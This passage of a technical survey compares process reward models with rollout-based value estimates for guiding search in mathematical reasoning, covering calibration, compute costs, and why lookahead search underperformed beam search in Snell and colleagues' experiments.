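The Qwen team also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to be labeled correct. The more successes they required beyond one, the worse the PRM did on both tests. A stricter rule marks more sound steps as wrong where the policy struggles, and for these data that probably did more harm than the one-success rule does by accepting wrong steps that the policy later repairs. The larger gain came from a filter that kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed it. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones on the filtered data, but there was little difference on the unfiltered data. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, combines the filter with hard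 labels. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, 1.4 points above the majority vote.

### How far the scores lie from success rates

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) mainly studied that same PRM in *Know What You Don't Know*. They took partial solutions from six language models, ran rollouts from each partial solution to measure its success rate, and compared that rate with the PRM's score. Their main measure was the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the two. On MATH-500, it was 0.10 for solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.24 for those from the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it reached 0.41 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and nearly all of that error came from PRM scores that were too high.

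For comparison, the variance formula with *K* = 1 gives a single rollout with a checked answer an expected squared error of *V*(1 − *V*), which is at most 0.25. Scoring every step 0.5 also keeps the squared error at or below 0.25. The PRM's error was above 0.25 for four of the six models on AIME. Even where its error was lowest, at 0.10 on MATH-500, two or three checked rollouts would probably have come closer to the true value.

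This comparison puts the PRM at a disadvantage because its labels had been filtered for correctness. On AIME, a step can be correct even when the model that wrote it has little chance of solving the problem. Park and colleagues observe that success depends on the model and on how it generates text, and the PRM receives neither as input. This may also explain why the error on AIME was largest for the models distilled from R1 and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, whose steps were perhaps bad enough for the PRM to score them low.

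Scores that are uniformly too high don't change a ranking, but they do harm when a program uses them as probabilities. Park and colleagues set the number of samples for each problem with the formula

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that one sample is correct and *C* is the desired chance that at least one is. With *C* = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples, the raw scores were so high that the program drew about one sample per problem. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 was then 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when it always drew 64. Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's last layer on rollout success rates from 500 training problems, so that it predicted a cautious lower estimate as well as a middle one. With the lower estimate, the program drew 64% of the full number of samples and reached 46.2%.

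Retraining also cut the largest error on AIME from 0.41 to 0.07. On a benchmark where most attempts fail, a model can achieve part of such a gain just by giving every step a low score. The gain doesn't show that the new scores rank steps better, and Park and colleagues kept the original PRM for ranking. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) predict the range of plausible success rates in a different way. They report much smaller calibration errors than with Park and colleagues' method, for PRMs whose rankings were already reliable.

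More accurate probabilities have brought only modest gains in choosing answers. Qiao and colleagues added several scoring layers to one model, gave more weight to those that seemed reliable for each case, then shifted weight towards the lower scores to counter overestimation. Averaged over four benchmarks with images, the squared error against rollout success rates fell from 0.209 to 0.173. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote.

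### Nine rollouts against a value network

The most direct comparison between a learned model and rollouts comes from reinforcement learning. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, trains a value network alongside the policy and uses its predictions to decide which parts of a solution deserve credit for the result. Like an OVM, the network is trained to predict the final result from every point in a solution. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) replaced the network's predictions with the average score of *K* = 9 rollouts from each step, checked against known answers, and left the rest of PPO unchanged.

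To compare the two kinds of estimate against a reference, they ran 256 rollouts from each step of DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems and took the success rate, which has a standard error of about 0.03 or less. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this reference. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over the course of training, while the accuracy of the nine-rollout estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout. The network also gave high scores to some steps that were almost certain to fail and low scores to some that were almost certain to succeed.

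The 70% to 90% rate for rollouts is possible only if a large share of the steps are easy cases, with true values close to 0 or 1, where all nine rollouts usually agree. Nine rollouts can only produce scores that are multiples of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest scores are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss it by 0.056 and so always count as wrong.

A search depends more on the ranking of alternatives, and here the network did far worse. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the step with the highest estimate also had the highest reference value. Random choice would succeed about one time in five. The network hardly beat that for most of training and improved only slightly towards the end. Estimates from nine rollouts identified the best step much more often at every stage.

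By the standard measure, the network had trained well, with its predictions explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the reference values. The contrast probably arises because most of this variation lies between problems, so a network can do well by telling easy problems from hard ones. But five continuations of one partial solution share the same problem, and most steps in these data barely changed the chance of success, so a search has to choose between continuations based on small differences in value.

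The network's average error grew from the early steps of a solution to the late ones, while the rollouts' error shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps look much like the training data, so the network can rely on memory, but that later steps are too varied for this. Rollouts become more accurate because the policy's ending becomes more predictable as the text gets longer, which reduces the sampling error.

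The rollouts made each training step slower, but the policy needed fewer steps:

| Policy | Hardware | Training step with value network | Training step with nine rollouts | Training steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 4 A100 GPUs | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 8 H100 GPUs | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

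In tests of RhoMath with *K* = 1, 3 and 9, accuracy rose with each increase in *K*, and the larger values also led to faster progress per hour. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the value network and its training data take up 112 GB of GPU memory. The reported times are for training and include writing the solutions and updating the policy, so they don't show how long it takes to score a step in a search, where a learned model is already trained and only has to process the text it scores.

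A value network inside PPO is also a poor proxy for a PRM. The policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the values the network must predict change too, and it gets only one final result per solution to train on. Developers of a PRM can hold the policy fixed, collect several rollouts for each step and train on hundreds of thousands of solutions before any search begins. The near-chance ranking therefore applies to PPO's value networks, and an offline PRM may rank steps much better. The comparison also gives rollouts an advantage they would lack in a search at test time, when there is no known answer to check the nine endings against.

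### Training a model for search

The small differences between sibling steps are a problem for any scorer, and one remedy is to measure them under another policy. Setlur and colleagues train what they call a process advantage verifier, which predicts the progress that a step makes for a second policy, the prover. Beam search then ranks candidates by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the value after the step under the policy $\pi$ that writes the solution, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in value under the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

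By their analysis, a good prover separates the policy's steps more sharply than the policy does, without being too different from it. Best-of-*K* sampling from the policy is a convenient choice of prover, and they used *K* = 4 in their search experiments. Suppose two candidate steps on a hard problem have values of 0.01 and 0.03. If the prover makes four attempts and keeps a correct one whenever there is one, its chances of success are 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04 and 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.11. The gap grows from 0.02 to about 0.075, so a model is more likely to learn it. With a thousand attempts, the prover would almost always succeed from either step, and the gap would nearly vanish. This method deliberately introduces what Qiao and colleagues call a mismatch between policies, because the mismatched policy gives a clearer signal.

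In tests with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, beam search with these scores was 8% to 10% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than best-of-N with a model that scores complete solutions. The comparison changes both the search method and the scorer, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from scoring progress.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes another approach and makes the score of each step depend explicitly on the score before it. For every step *t*, the model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an existing error. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step *t* is then

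$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

with $g_0 = 1$. Take a solution whose score stands at 0.90 when a dubious step arrives, with a break probability of 0.60 and a repair probability of 0.20. The score drops to 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.38. If the next step corrects the slip, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.70, the score recovers to about 0.80.

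The chain can be trained on two kinds of labels. Human labels from PRM800K train the scores at individual steps, and the correctness of whole solutions trains the last score. Since the last score depends on all the breaks and repairs before it, training on the outcome also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. Blocking that influence lowered beam search accuracy by 6.7 points, and removing the possibility of repair lowered it by 3.3 points.

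The resulting score is closer to correctness than to value, because it describes the reasoning so far and doesn't forecast how a given policy will continue. It nevertheless did well in search. All the scorers below use a 4-billion-parameter model and guide the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with four partial solutions kept and twelve continuations of each:

| Scorer | MATH-500 | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| PRM with human labels only | 61.4% | 52.7% |
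| OVM | 74.9% | 63.0% |
| Reasoning state propagation | 79.8% | 67.9% |

In the same work's best-of-N tests, Qwen3-1.7B solved 65.8% of the MATH-500 problems with a single sample. Search with the human-labelled PRM did worse than that, although this PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. Search with the OVM, which was trained offline only on final outcomes, did clearly better than a single sample. Labels much like those used to train PPO's value network can therefore produce a scorer that is useful for ranking unfinished solutions.

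Here too, the results for finding errors differ from those for guiding search. With human labels alone, the propagation model reached 59.7% in beam search, averaged over the two benchmarks with eight continuations, and an F1 of 58.3 on ProcessBench. With outcome labels alone, it reached 69.5% in beam search and an F1 of 56.2. With both, it reached 72.2% and 65.8, so adding human labels to outcome labels improved search by 2.7 points and error detection by 9.6.

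## How much more do rollouts cost than a learned score?

Suppose a beam search considers 16 candidates at every step, on problems whose solutions take 10 steps of 50 tokens each. If a PRM scores the candidates without completing them, the policy generates 16 × 10 × 50 = 8,000 tokens, the same as for 16 complete solutions.

Lookahead of depth 3 adds up to three steps to each candidate. Candidates at steps 1 to 7 get three extra steps, those at step 8 get two, those at step 9 get one, and those at step 10, the last step, get none. The total is 24 extra steps for each of the 16 places in the search, or 19,200 tokens across all 16. A full rollout adds nine steps to a candidate at step 1, eight at step 2 and so on, which totals 45 steps for each place, or 36,000 tokens across all 16. Eight full rollouts per candidate add 288,000 tokens.

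| Scoring method | Tokens the policy writes | Relative to beam search | Complete solutions for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 8,000 | 1 | 16 |
| Lookahead of depth 3 | 27,200 | 3.4 | 54 |
| One full rollout per candidate | 44,000 | 5.5 | 88 |
| Eight full rollouts per candidate | 296,000 | 37 | 592 |

The last column gives the number of independent solutions that best-of-N could sample with the same number of tokens. A search with eight rollouts per candidate has to do better than choosing among 592 such solutions.

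### The general formula and the rule N × (k + 1)

With *T* steps of equal length, a full rollout after step *t* writes the remaining *T* − *t* steps. Summed over all steps, this is *T*(*T* − 1)/2, compared with the *T* steps that plain beam search writes. With *K* full rollouts per candidate, the cost relative to beam search is therefore

$$1 + \frac{K(T-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total, because there are twice as many places to score and the rollouts are twice as long. For a single lookahead of depth *k*, the factor is

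$$1 + k - \frac{k(k+1)}{2T}$$

The last term is the saving from rollouts that reach the end of the solution early.

Snell and colleagues leave that term out. They measure compute in sampled answers and count lookahead as *N* × (*k* + 1), where *N* is the number of candidates per step. This gives a factor of 4 at depth 3, but their rollouts stop at the end of the solution, so the true factor in this example is 3.4. With a budget of 256 answers, their rule allows 64 candidates per step, while counting tokens would allow 75. The overestimate shrinks as solutions get longer. The true factor is 2.8 at five steps and 3.85 at 40, the most their beam search allowed. The rule puts lookahead at a disadvantage, but a beam about a sixth larger is a small correction in a study whose budgets go up to 256.

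### What the learned model has to read

Token counts like these leave out the PRM's compute, although it has to read every candidate. A common approximation is that a model with *P* parameters needs 2*P* floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each token it reads or writes. If the PRM is as large as the policy and caches its intermediate results so that it reads each new token only once, beam search takes twice the FLOPs of the policy alone.

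Without a cache, the PRM rereads the solution from the beginning at each step. It reads 50 tokens per candidate at step 1, 100 at step 2 and so on, for a total of 44,000 over the whole search, not counting the text of the problem. The policy writes the same number of tokens with one full rollout per candidate. If an uncached PRM scores the endpoints of those rollouts, it has to read 160 finished solutions, or 80,000 tokens.

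Published estimates count the compute for this reading very differently. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) both count 2*P* FLOPs per PRM call, as if the PRM read a single token. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) doubles this to 4*P* per call to allow for overhead. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts 2*P* for every input token on every call.

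| Charge for the PRM | Source | PRM's FLOPs as a share of the policy's in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Snell and colleagues | 0% |
| One token per call | Chen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 2% |
| 4*P* per call | *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* | 4% |
| Every input token on every call | *Refining Over Resampling* | 550% |

The cached figure would be 100%. Counting only one token per call makes sense only if the PRM has already processed the rest of the text, and that processing also takes compute.

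How the scorer's tokens are counted matters most when the scorer is as large as the policy. Wang and colleagues guide their smallest policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a value model of the same size that scores solutions of up to 16,384 tokens at intervals of 4,096. They estimate that the value model uses 0.024% as much compute as the policy. This estimate counts only four tokens per full-length solution, although the value model has to read all 16,384. Reading each token once would take as much compute as generating it, and rereading from the start at each interval would take 2.5 times as much. They therefore overstate the FLOPs that guided search saves over a majority vote with this policy. With their 14-billion-parameter policy, reading each token once would take only about 11% of the policy's compute.

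Sharing layers between PRMs can reduce the compute spent on reading. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a 28-layer PRM with two scoring branches that differ only in the last four layers, so the pair would count as an estimated 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. The tested implementation kept the PRMs separate.

### Time, memory and parallel sampling

Comparing FLOPs overstates how long reading takes relative to writing, because a graphics processor (GPU) can read all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write them one after another. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured both FLOPs and time on a single H100 GPU with problems from AIME 2025. A 32-billion-parameter policy took 1,434 seconds to write 32 solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer took 1.66 seconds to score them. Scoring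 used 2.0% of the FLOPs of writing but 0.1% of the time, so the GPU performed about 18 times as many FLOPs per second when scoring as when writing.

That test favoured the scorer, which read each solution only once, after it was finished and with the long thinking text removed. A PRM inside a search reads more text and runs more often. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives a less favourable ratio for finished mathematics solutions. It estimates that writing 92,160 of them took 48 to 60 GPU-hours and scoring them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B took 4 to 6, roughly a tenth as long. For step-by-step search, Chen and colleagues profiled their own system and found that PRM calls took up a growing share of the total time.

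A scorer loses this advantage if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because it then takes about as much compute as a rollout, or more. Montgomery and colleagues also timed Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter scorer that works this way. It took 3,424 seconds to check each of the 32 solutions twice, more than twice as long as it took to write them. Executable checks also take compute. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, running a program on its tests took 20 to 30 seconds of CPU time, not GPU time.

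Rollouts from one candidate can run in parallel, and caching their shared opening means the policy doesn't have to process it again for each rollout. In the worked example, plain beam search generates 500 tokens in sequence. Full rollouts raise this to 2,750, or 5.5 times as many, because each round's rollouts must finish before the search can choose between candidates. With unlimited hardware, the increase would be the same for one rollout per candidate as for eight.

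In practice, a GPU has room for only a limited number of solutions at once, so generating many takes longer. In the measurements by Montgomery and colleagues, four solutions took 288 seconds, barely more than the 273 seconds for one, but 16 took 783 and 128 took 5,514. Going from one to eight rollouts for each of 16 candidates raises the number of parallel texts from 16 to 128. If times grew in the same proportion as in those measurements, the search with eight rollouts would take about 33 times as long as plain beam search, close to the factor of 37 in tokens. Shorter solutions need less memory each, so more of them would fit on the GPU at once. A 7-billion-parameter PRM, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 14 GB of memory that could otherwise hold more solutions in progress.

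### When a learned model repays its training

A PRM needs the most compute before the search, for labelling and training. Suppose a developer labels 440,000 ten-step solutions, as many as in the Math-Shepherd data that the Qwen team tested, with eight rollouts per step. Each solution takes 500 tokens to write. One rollout from each of its steps adds up to 45 further steps of 50 tokens, so labelling it takes 8 × 45 × 50 = 18,000 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times the FLOPs of reading it. If the PRM is as large as the policy and trains on the data once, writing the solutions, labelling them and training the PRM take as many FLOPs as writing 8.8 billion tokens, and the rollouts account for 90% of that.

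At test time, a cached PRM reads 8,000 tokens per problem and replaces either 36,000 or 288,000 tokens of rollouts. The net saving is 28,000 or 280,000 tokens:

| The PRM replaces | Test problems needed to repay its cost |
|---|---|
| One full rollout per candidate | 314,000 |
| Eight full rollouts per candidate | 31,400 |

An uncached PRM reads 44,000 tokens per problem and never matches the efficiency of single rollouts in FLOPs, though it probably would in wall-clock time. This calculation also assumes that checking the endpoint of a rollout takes no compute. If a learned model has to score the endpoints, the search must run both the model and the rollouts, so the model doesn't replace any rollouts.

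Wang and colleagues report how much compute they used to train a value model for long solutions. They took 14 solutions to each problem from models of four sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it once from each point. This produced 2.5 million labelled texts with over 30 billion tokens, and took far fewer rollouts than labelling every step would. Training for five passes over the data took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs, or 3,072 GPU-hours. Based on the model size and token counts, training used about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and generating the labels added at least 5% to that.

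Suppose this model guides a policy of its own size through 64 solutions of 16,384 tokens, scored in four blocks. By the same reasoning, it saves as much compute as it took to build after about 1.1 million problems if it replaces one rollout per candidate, and after about 49,000 if it replaces eight. It would break even sooner in GPU-hours, because training a model and reading text use the hardware more efficiently than generating text.

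A popular service will easily answer that many questions, but a research group that tests on a few hundred problems won't. Someone who downloads a published PRM doesn't have to train one. But Wang and colleagues expect that a much stronger policy would need a new value model, which would restart the count of questions.

### Solutions of thousands of tokens

Reasoning models write solutions far longer than the 500-token example. A 16,384-token solution has about 328 steps of 50 tokens each. At that length, beam search with one full rollout per candidate generates 164 times as many tokens as beam search without rollouts. With 16 candidates per step, a single problem would need 43 million tokens.

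A search can score less often. With blocks of 4,096 tokens there are four scoring points, and the formula gives 2.5 times as many tokens as beam search for one rollout and 13 times as many for eight. These factors are lower than in the short example, but the totals are still large, at 655,000 and 3.4 million tokens. Larger blocks don't necessarily reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens with their value model on AIME 2024, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested.

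The formula leaves out two drawbacks of long rollouts. As many as half of the solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter policy hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer, so the search can spend that many tokens on a rollout and learn only that it didn't finish. Later tokens also take more compute, because the model relates each token to everything before it. Wang and colleagues leave this out of their estimate, as is common, but by their own formula it adds nearly half to the compute for the last token with the smallest model.

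### Making rollouts cheaper

The simplest way to get more from the tokens spent on rollouts is to keep the solutions they finish. In the worked example, one full rollout per candidate leaves the search with 160 finished solutions, 144 from rollouts and 16 from the search itself. Writing solutions from scratch with the same 44,000 tokens would produce only 88. Many of the 160 share opening steps, including any mistakes in them, so they are less useful in a vote than 160 independent attempts would be. Still, counting rollout tokens only as scoring overhead ignores the answers that rollouts also produce.

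Predictive-Decoding, a method from *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), reuses the text of its rollouts. Before each step, the policy samples several continuations that run a few steps ahead. The method weights each continuation by its probability under the policy, draws one at random according to the weights, and keeps only its first step. It saves all the continuations in a pool. At the next step, it adds every pooled continuation whose opening matches the solution so far to the newly sampled ones. An earlier continuation that took the chosen step is also a sample of what the policy would write after that step, so the method can use it again without generating more text.

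On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, recycling raised the share of problems solved at every number of samples. Costs are relative to writing one solution without lookahead:

| Continuations per step | Relative cost | Without recycling | With recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 47.6% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 13.2 | 46.3% | 54.3% |
| 6 | 19.9 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 26.4 | 49.4% | 57.3% |

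Two continuations with recycling did slightly better than eight without it, using a quarter of the compute. The difference was three problems, and the dip at six shows how noisy the results are, but recycling did better in all four comparisons. The saving probably depends on the task, because short commands and lines of code often recur word for word, while two explanations of the same algebra rarely do. Recycling also introduces a bias. The continuation that the search just followed is more likely than the others to have scored high, partly by luck, and reusing it carries that luck into the next decision.

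A search can also stop early. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests DPTS, an MCTS-based method that explores freely until it has five finished solutions. After that, it starts a new rollout only from a partial solution that scores higher than the best finished one. This rule saves nothing until there are finished solutions to compare with, which took a long time on MATH-500. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem, DPTS finished at least one solution on only 29.4% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, it did so on 71.2%.

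Mahila and colleagues also tested SSDP, which merges steps with similar meaning to avoid exploring the same idea twice. It finished a solution to 68.8% of the problems within 3,000 tokens. But merging permanently discards branches, and SSDP used only about 2,000 tokens on average even when allowed 10,000. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems and solved 23.7%, while DPTS solved 28.4%.

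Unlike lookahead, the search by Chen and colleagues drops weak candidates before extending the rest, which reduces the text it generates. The survivors continue for a few steps without scoring, then branch again. With four survivors, four branches each and a score at every third step, the policy writes 24 steps per cycle, compared with 48 for beam search. On MATH-500, with the scoring interval tuned on separate problems, this search reached 89.9% with 46% of the FLOPs that beam search needed for 89.3%. Frequent scoring still helped a weaker policy, which made more mistakes between scores.

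By the same logic, rollouts could be saved for close decisions. If a beam search keeps four of 16 candidates, only those near the cut-off are in doubt. Giving eight full rollouts each to the fourth- and fifth-ranked candidates, and none to the rest, reduces the total in the worked example from 296,000 tokens to 44,000. The rollouts can also stop early once the order of the two candidates is settled. If one has succeeded in all of its first five rollouts and the other in none, the last three for each can't reverse the result.

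How much accuracy this would preserve depends on the PRM. Rollouts are least useful when two candidates have nearly the same true value, because telling them apart takes many rollouts and choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. Rollouts help when the PRM gives similar scores to candidates whose true values are far apart. They can't help with a good candidate that the PRM ranks twelfth, since it never gets a rollout.

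## Why did lookahead search do worse than beam search?

In the best-known test of lookahead search, Snell and colleagues (2024) compared it with beam search and best-of-N on 500 test questions from the MATH benchmark. At equal generation budgets, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods. They gave two explanations, the extra computation rollouts require and stronger exploitation of the PRM, but their published results don't show which is right. A simpler possibility is that a lookahead score is no more accurate than the PRM score it replaces.

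### The 2024 experiment

The policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that solved some MATH problems but far from all of them. Snell and colleagues first used a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K, but even best-of-N could exploit it, probably because the solutions in that dataset came from GPT-4, which writes differently from PaLM 2. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, describes how they trained a replacement. They sampled 16 solutions per training question from the policy, ran 16 rollouts from every step with the same model and prompt, and trained the PRM on the share that succeeded. The PRM therefore estimates the value of a partial solution under the same policy that the search uses.

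All the searches used this PRM, and lookahead applied it at the end of a greedy rollout. Beam search sampled *N* candidates at each step, kept the best *N*/*M* and sampled *M* continuations of each. *M* was either 4 or the square root of the budget. Lookahead of depth 3 ran with both values of *M*, and lookahead of depth 1 ran only with the square root.

Lookahead of depth *k* with *N* candidates per step counts as *N* × (*k* + 1) solutions. At the largest budget, 256 solutions, beam search could therefore compare 256 candidates per step, while lookahead could compare 128 at depth 1 and 64 at depth 3. With *M* = 4, beam search kept 64 partial solutions at that budget and lookahead of depth 3 kept 16. The 2025 version also doubles the count for every method that uses the PRM, which changes the comparison with majority voting but not the one between beam search and lookahead.

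Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. To see where search helped, Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the policy solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then compared beam search (*M* = 4) with best-of-N in each group:

| Difficulty group | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
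|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search gets worse as the budget grows; best-of-N doesn't |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search is consistently better |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither makes much progress |

They suggest that on easy questions the PRM is mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder questions the policy rarely finds the correct answer, and search can guide it to that answer. Two other PaLM 2 models gave broadly similar patterns. None of these breakdowns include lookahead, so they don't show whether it lost the most accuracy on easy questions, where search should exploit the PRM's errors most.

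### Extra cost or stronger exploitation

The 2024 version attributes lookahead's poor results to the computation its rollouts use. It also reports that search sometimes produced solutions that were padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long, and gives this as the reason why lookahead, "the most powerful search method", did worst. The 2025 version keeps the first explanation but drops the second, though it still attributes the diminishing returns of search in general to exploitation.

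The two explanations lead to different predictions. If looking ahead uses up budget without making the scores better or worse, then with *M* = 4, lookahead of depth 3 at a budget of 256 should perform like beam search at a budget of 64, because both compare 64 candidates per step. Its deficit should then equal the gain beam search makes between those two budgets, which should be large where accuracy rises steeply with the budget and small where it levels off. If lookahead instead exploits the PRM more strongly, it should do worse even with the same number of candidates, and the deficit should grow as the search gets wider.

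| Comparison | If only cost matters | If lookahead exploits the PRM more |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of candidates per step | Lookahead at least as good | Lookahead worse |
| Same budget | Lookahead worse wherever more candidates would help | Lookahead worse, unless having fewer candidates makes up for it |
| Growing budget | Gap closes once beam search levels off | Gap widens |
| Depth 3 against depth 1, same budget | Depth 3 worse | Depth 3 worse |

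Snell and colleagues compare the methods at equal budget, where both explanations predict the observed result. A reader could use their plot to compare the methods at equal numbers of candidates, by comparing lookahead of depth 3 at one budget with beam search at a quarter of that budget. Only the curves with *M* = 4 are suitable for this, because *M* changes with the budget in the other setting. Neither version of the paper reports the result of this comparison or gives the plotted values in a table. The test set has only 500 questions, so the standard error at an accuracy of 35% is 2.1 percentage points, and a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

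The appendix doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either, because all six search results it shows, with their step scores, come from plain beam search. The example of repetition is a problem about converting 42 "baps" to "daps". The solution reaches the correct answer, 40, by the fifth step, which scores 0.87. The model then writes several times that it has finished, in steps that mostly score around 0.9. These extra steps were unnecessary, but the answer remained correct.

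This form of lookahead is also probably not the more powerful search. With *N* candidates it chooses among *N* scores, just as beam search does, and at equal budget it has fewer candidates to choose from. Snell and colleagues follow a single continuation of each candidate. Trying many continuations and taking the best would be stronger optimisation. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) defines a lookahead beam search that does this, and it becomes exhaustive search once the lookahead is long enough.

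Lookahead could still exploit the PRM more than beam search does if endpoint scores are easier to exploit than scores at the current step. This might happen when a rollout finishes the solution early, because the PRM then scores a complete answer. If the PRM overrates brief, confident answers, lookahead would favour steps that lead to them. This would fit the very short solutions that Snell and colleagues saw, but they don't say that lookahead produced more of them.

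### What looking ahead adds to an exact score

Snell and colleagues expected a larger *k* to improve the scores if the PRM was accurate. For a rollout sampled from the policy, the opposite is closer to the truth. The value of a partial solution is already an average over everything the policy might write next. If $S_k$ is the partial solution after *k* more sampled steps, then

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[V(S_k)]$$

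A PRM that returned *V* exactly would therefore give the right score at the current step. Its score at the end of one sampled path would equal the right score plus a random error that averages zero.

In the earlier example of summing numbers, A has a value of 0.45 and B has 0.55. With exact scores, the search picks B. With a lookahead of one step, A scores 0.80 if the policy writes A1 and 0.10 if it writes A2, while B scores 0.60 or 0.50, so the search picks A half of the time. If the policy then finishes the solution by itself, the chance of success is 0.50 on average, which is the same as choosing between A and B at random and lower than the 0.55 without lookahead.

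The loss occurs because lookahead search keeps the candidate step but discards the rollout used to score it. If the search also kept the rollout, half of the time it would hold A1, at 0.80, and otherwise it would hold a continuation of B, at 0.55 on average, for an overall average of 0.675. The text and scores would be the same, but the search would benefit from a lucky rollout instead of only letting it distort the choice of first step.

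Real PRMs have errors of their own, so lookahead can help if the PRM is sufficiently more accurate at the endpoint. Write *r* for the PRM's score and $e_k$ for its error at the endpoint, and assume that this error is zero on average and unrelated to whether the path was lucky. The squared error of the lookahead score is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(S_k) - V(s))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(V(S_k)) + \mathbb{E}[e_k^2]$$

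Suppose each step moves the value up or down by 0.1, and the PRM's typical error at the current step is 0.20, a squared error of 0.04. One step of lookahead adds a variance of 0.01, so it helps only if the typical error at the endpoint is below 0.17. Three steps add 0.03, so the endpoint error must be below 0.10, half the error at the current step.

The requirement is often stricter for ranking, because an error shared by every partial solution doesn't change their order. A PRM that overrates every partial solution of a problem by 0.2 still ranks them correctly, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' results suggest that much of what a value network gets right or wrong concerns the problem as a whole. Chance affects each path separately, so it always disturbs the ranking.

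This argument applies closely to the 2024 test because the PRM was trained to predict the value under the search's own policy. If its predictions had been perfect, lookahead would have had nothing to correct. Whether lookahead could help depends on how the PRM's errors changed from early steps to late ones, which Snell and colleagues don't report.

One of their examples suggests that looking three steps ahead may add little information. The problem asks for the point on a line that is equally far from two other points, and the solution is correct. The PRM gives the first step 0.61 and the second step, a plan to use the distance formula, 0.01. Three steps later the score is still only 0.02, so a rollout of depth 3 along this path would hardly have changed the second step's score. The score reaches 0.12 at the step that gives the first coordinate, and 0.39 at the end. This later rise doesn't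 prove that the early scores were wrong, since even exact values tend to rise along a path that ends correctly.

Other work gives little reason to expect later scores to be generally more accurate. The value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested became less accurate towards the end of a solution, and Cinquin and colleagues found that their PRM became less reliable with depth. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows theoretically that partial solutions that cannot lead to a correct answer become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets longer.

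In other tasks, seeing a little more text or image can make judging much easier. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compares lookahead lengths from 0 to 256 tokens in a search over image tokens. A lookahead of 32 tokens worked best and was comparable to 256, possibly because about 32 tokens already show what the picture contains. A mathematical solution may also have points where judging becomes easier, for example where it produces a number that the scorer can substitute back into the problem.

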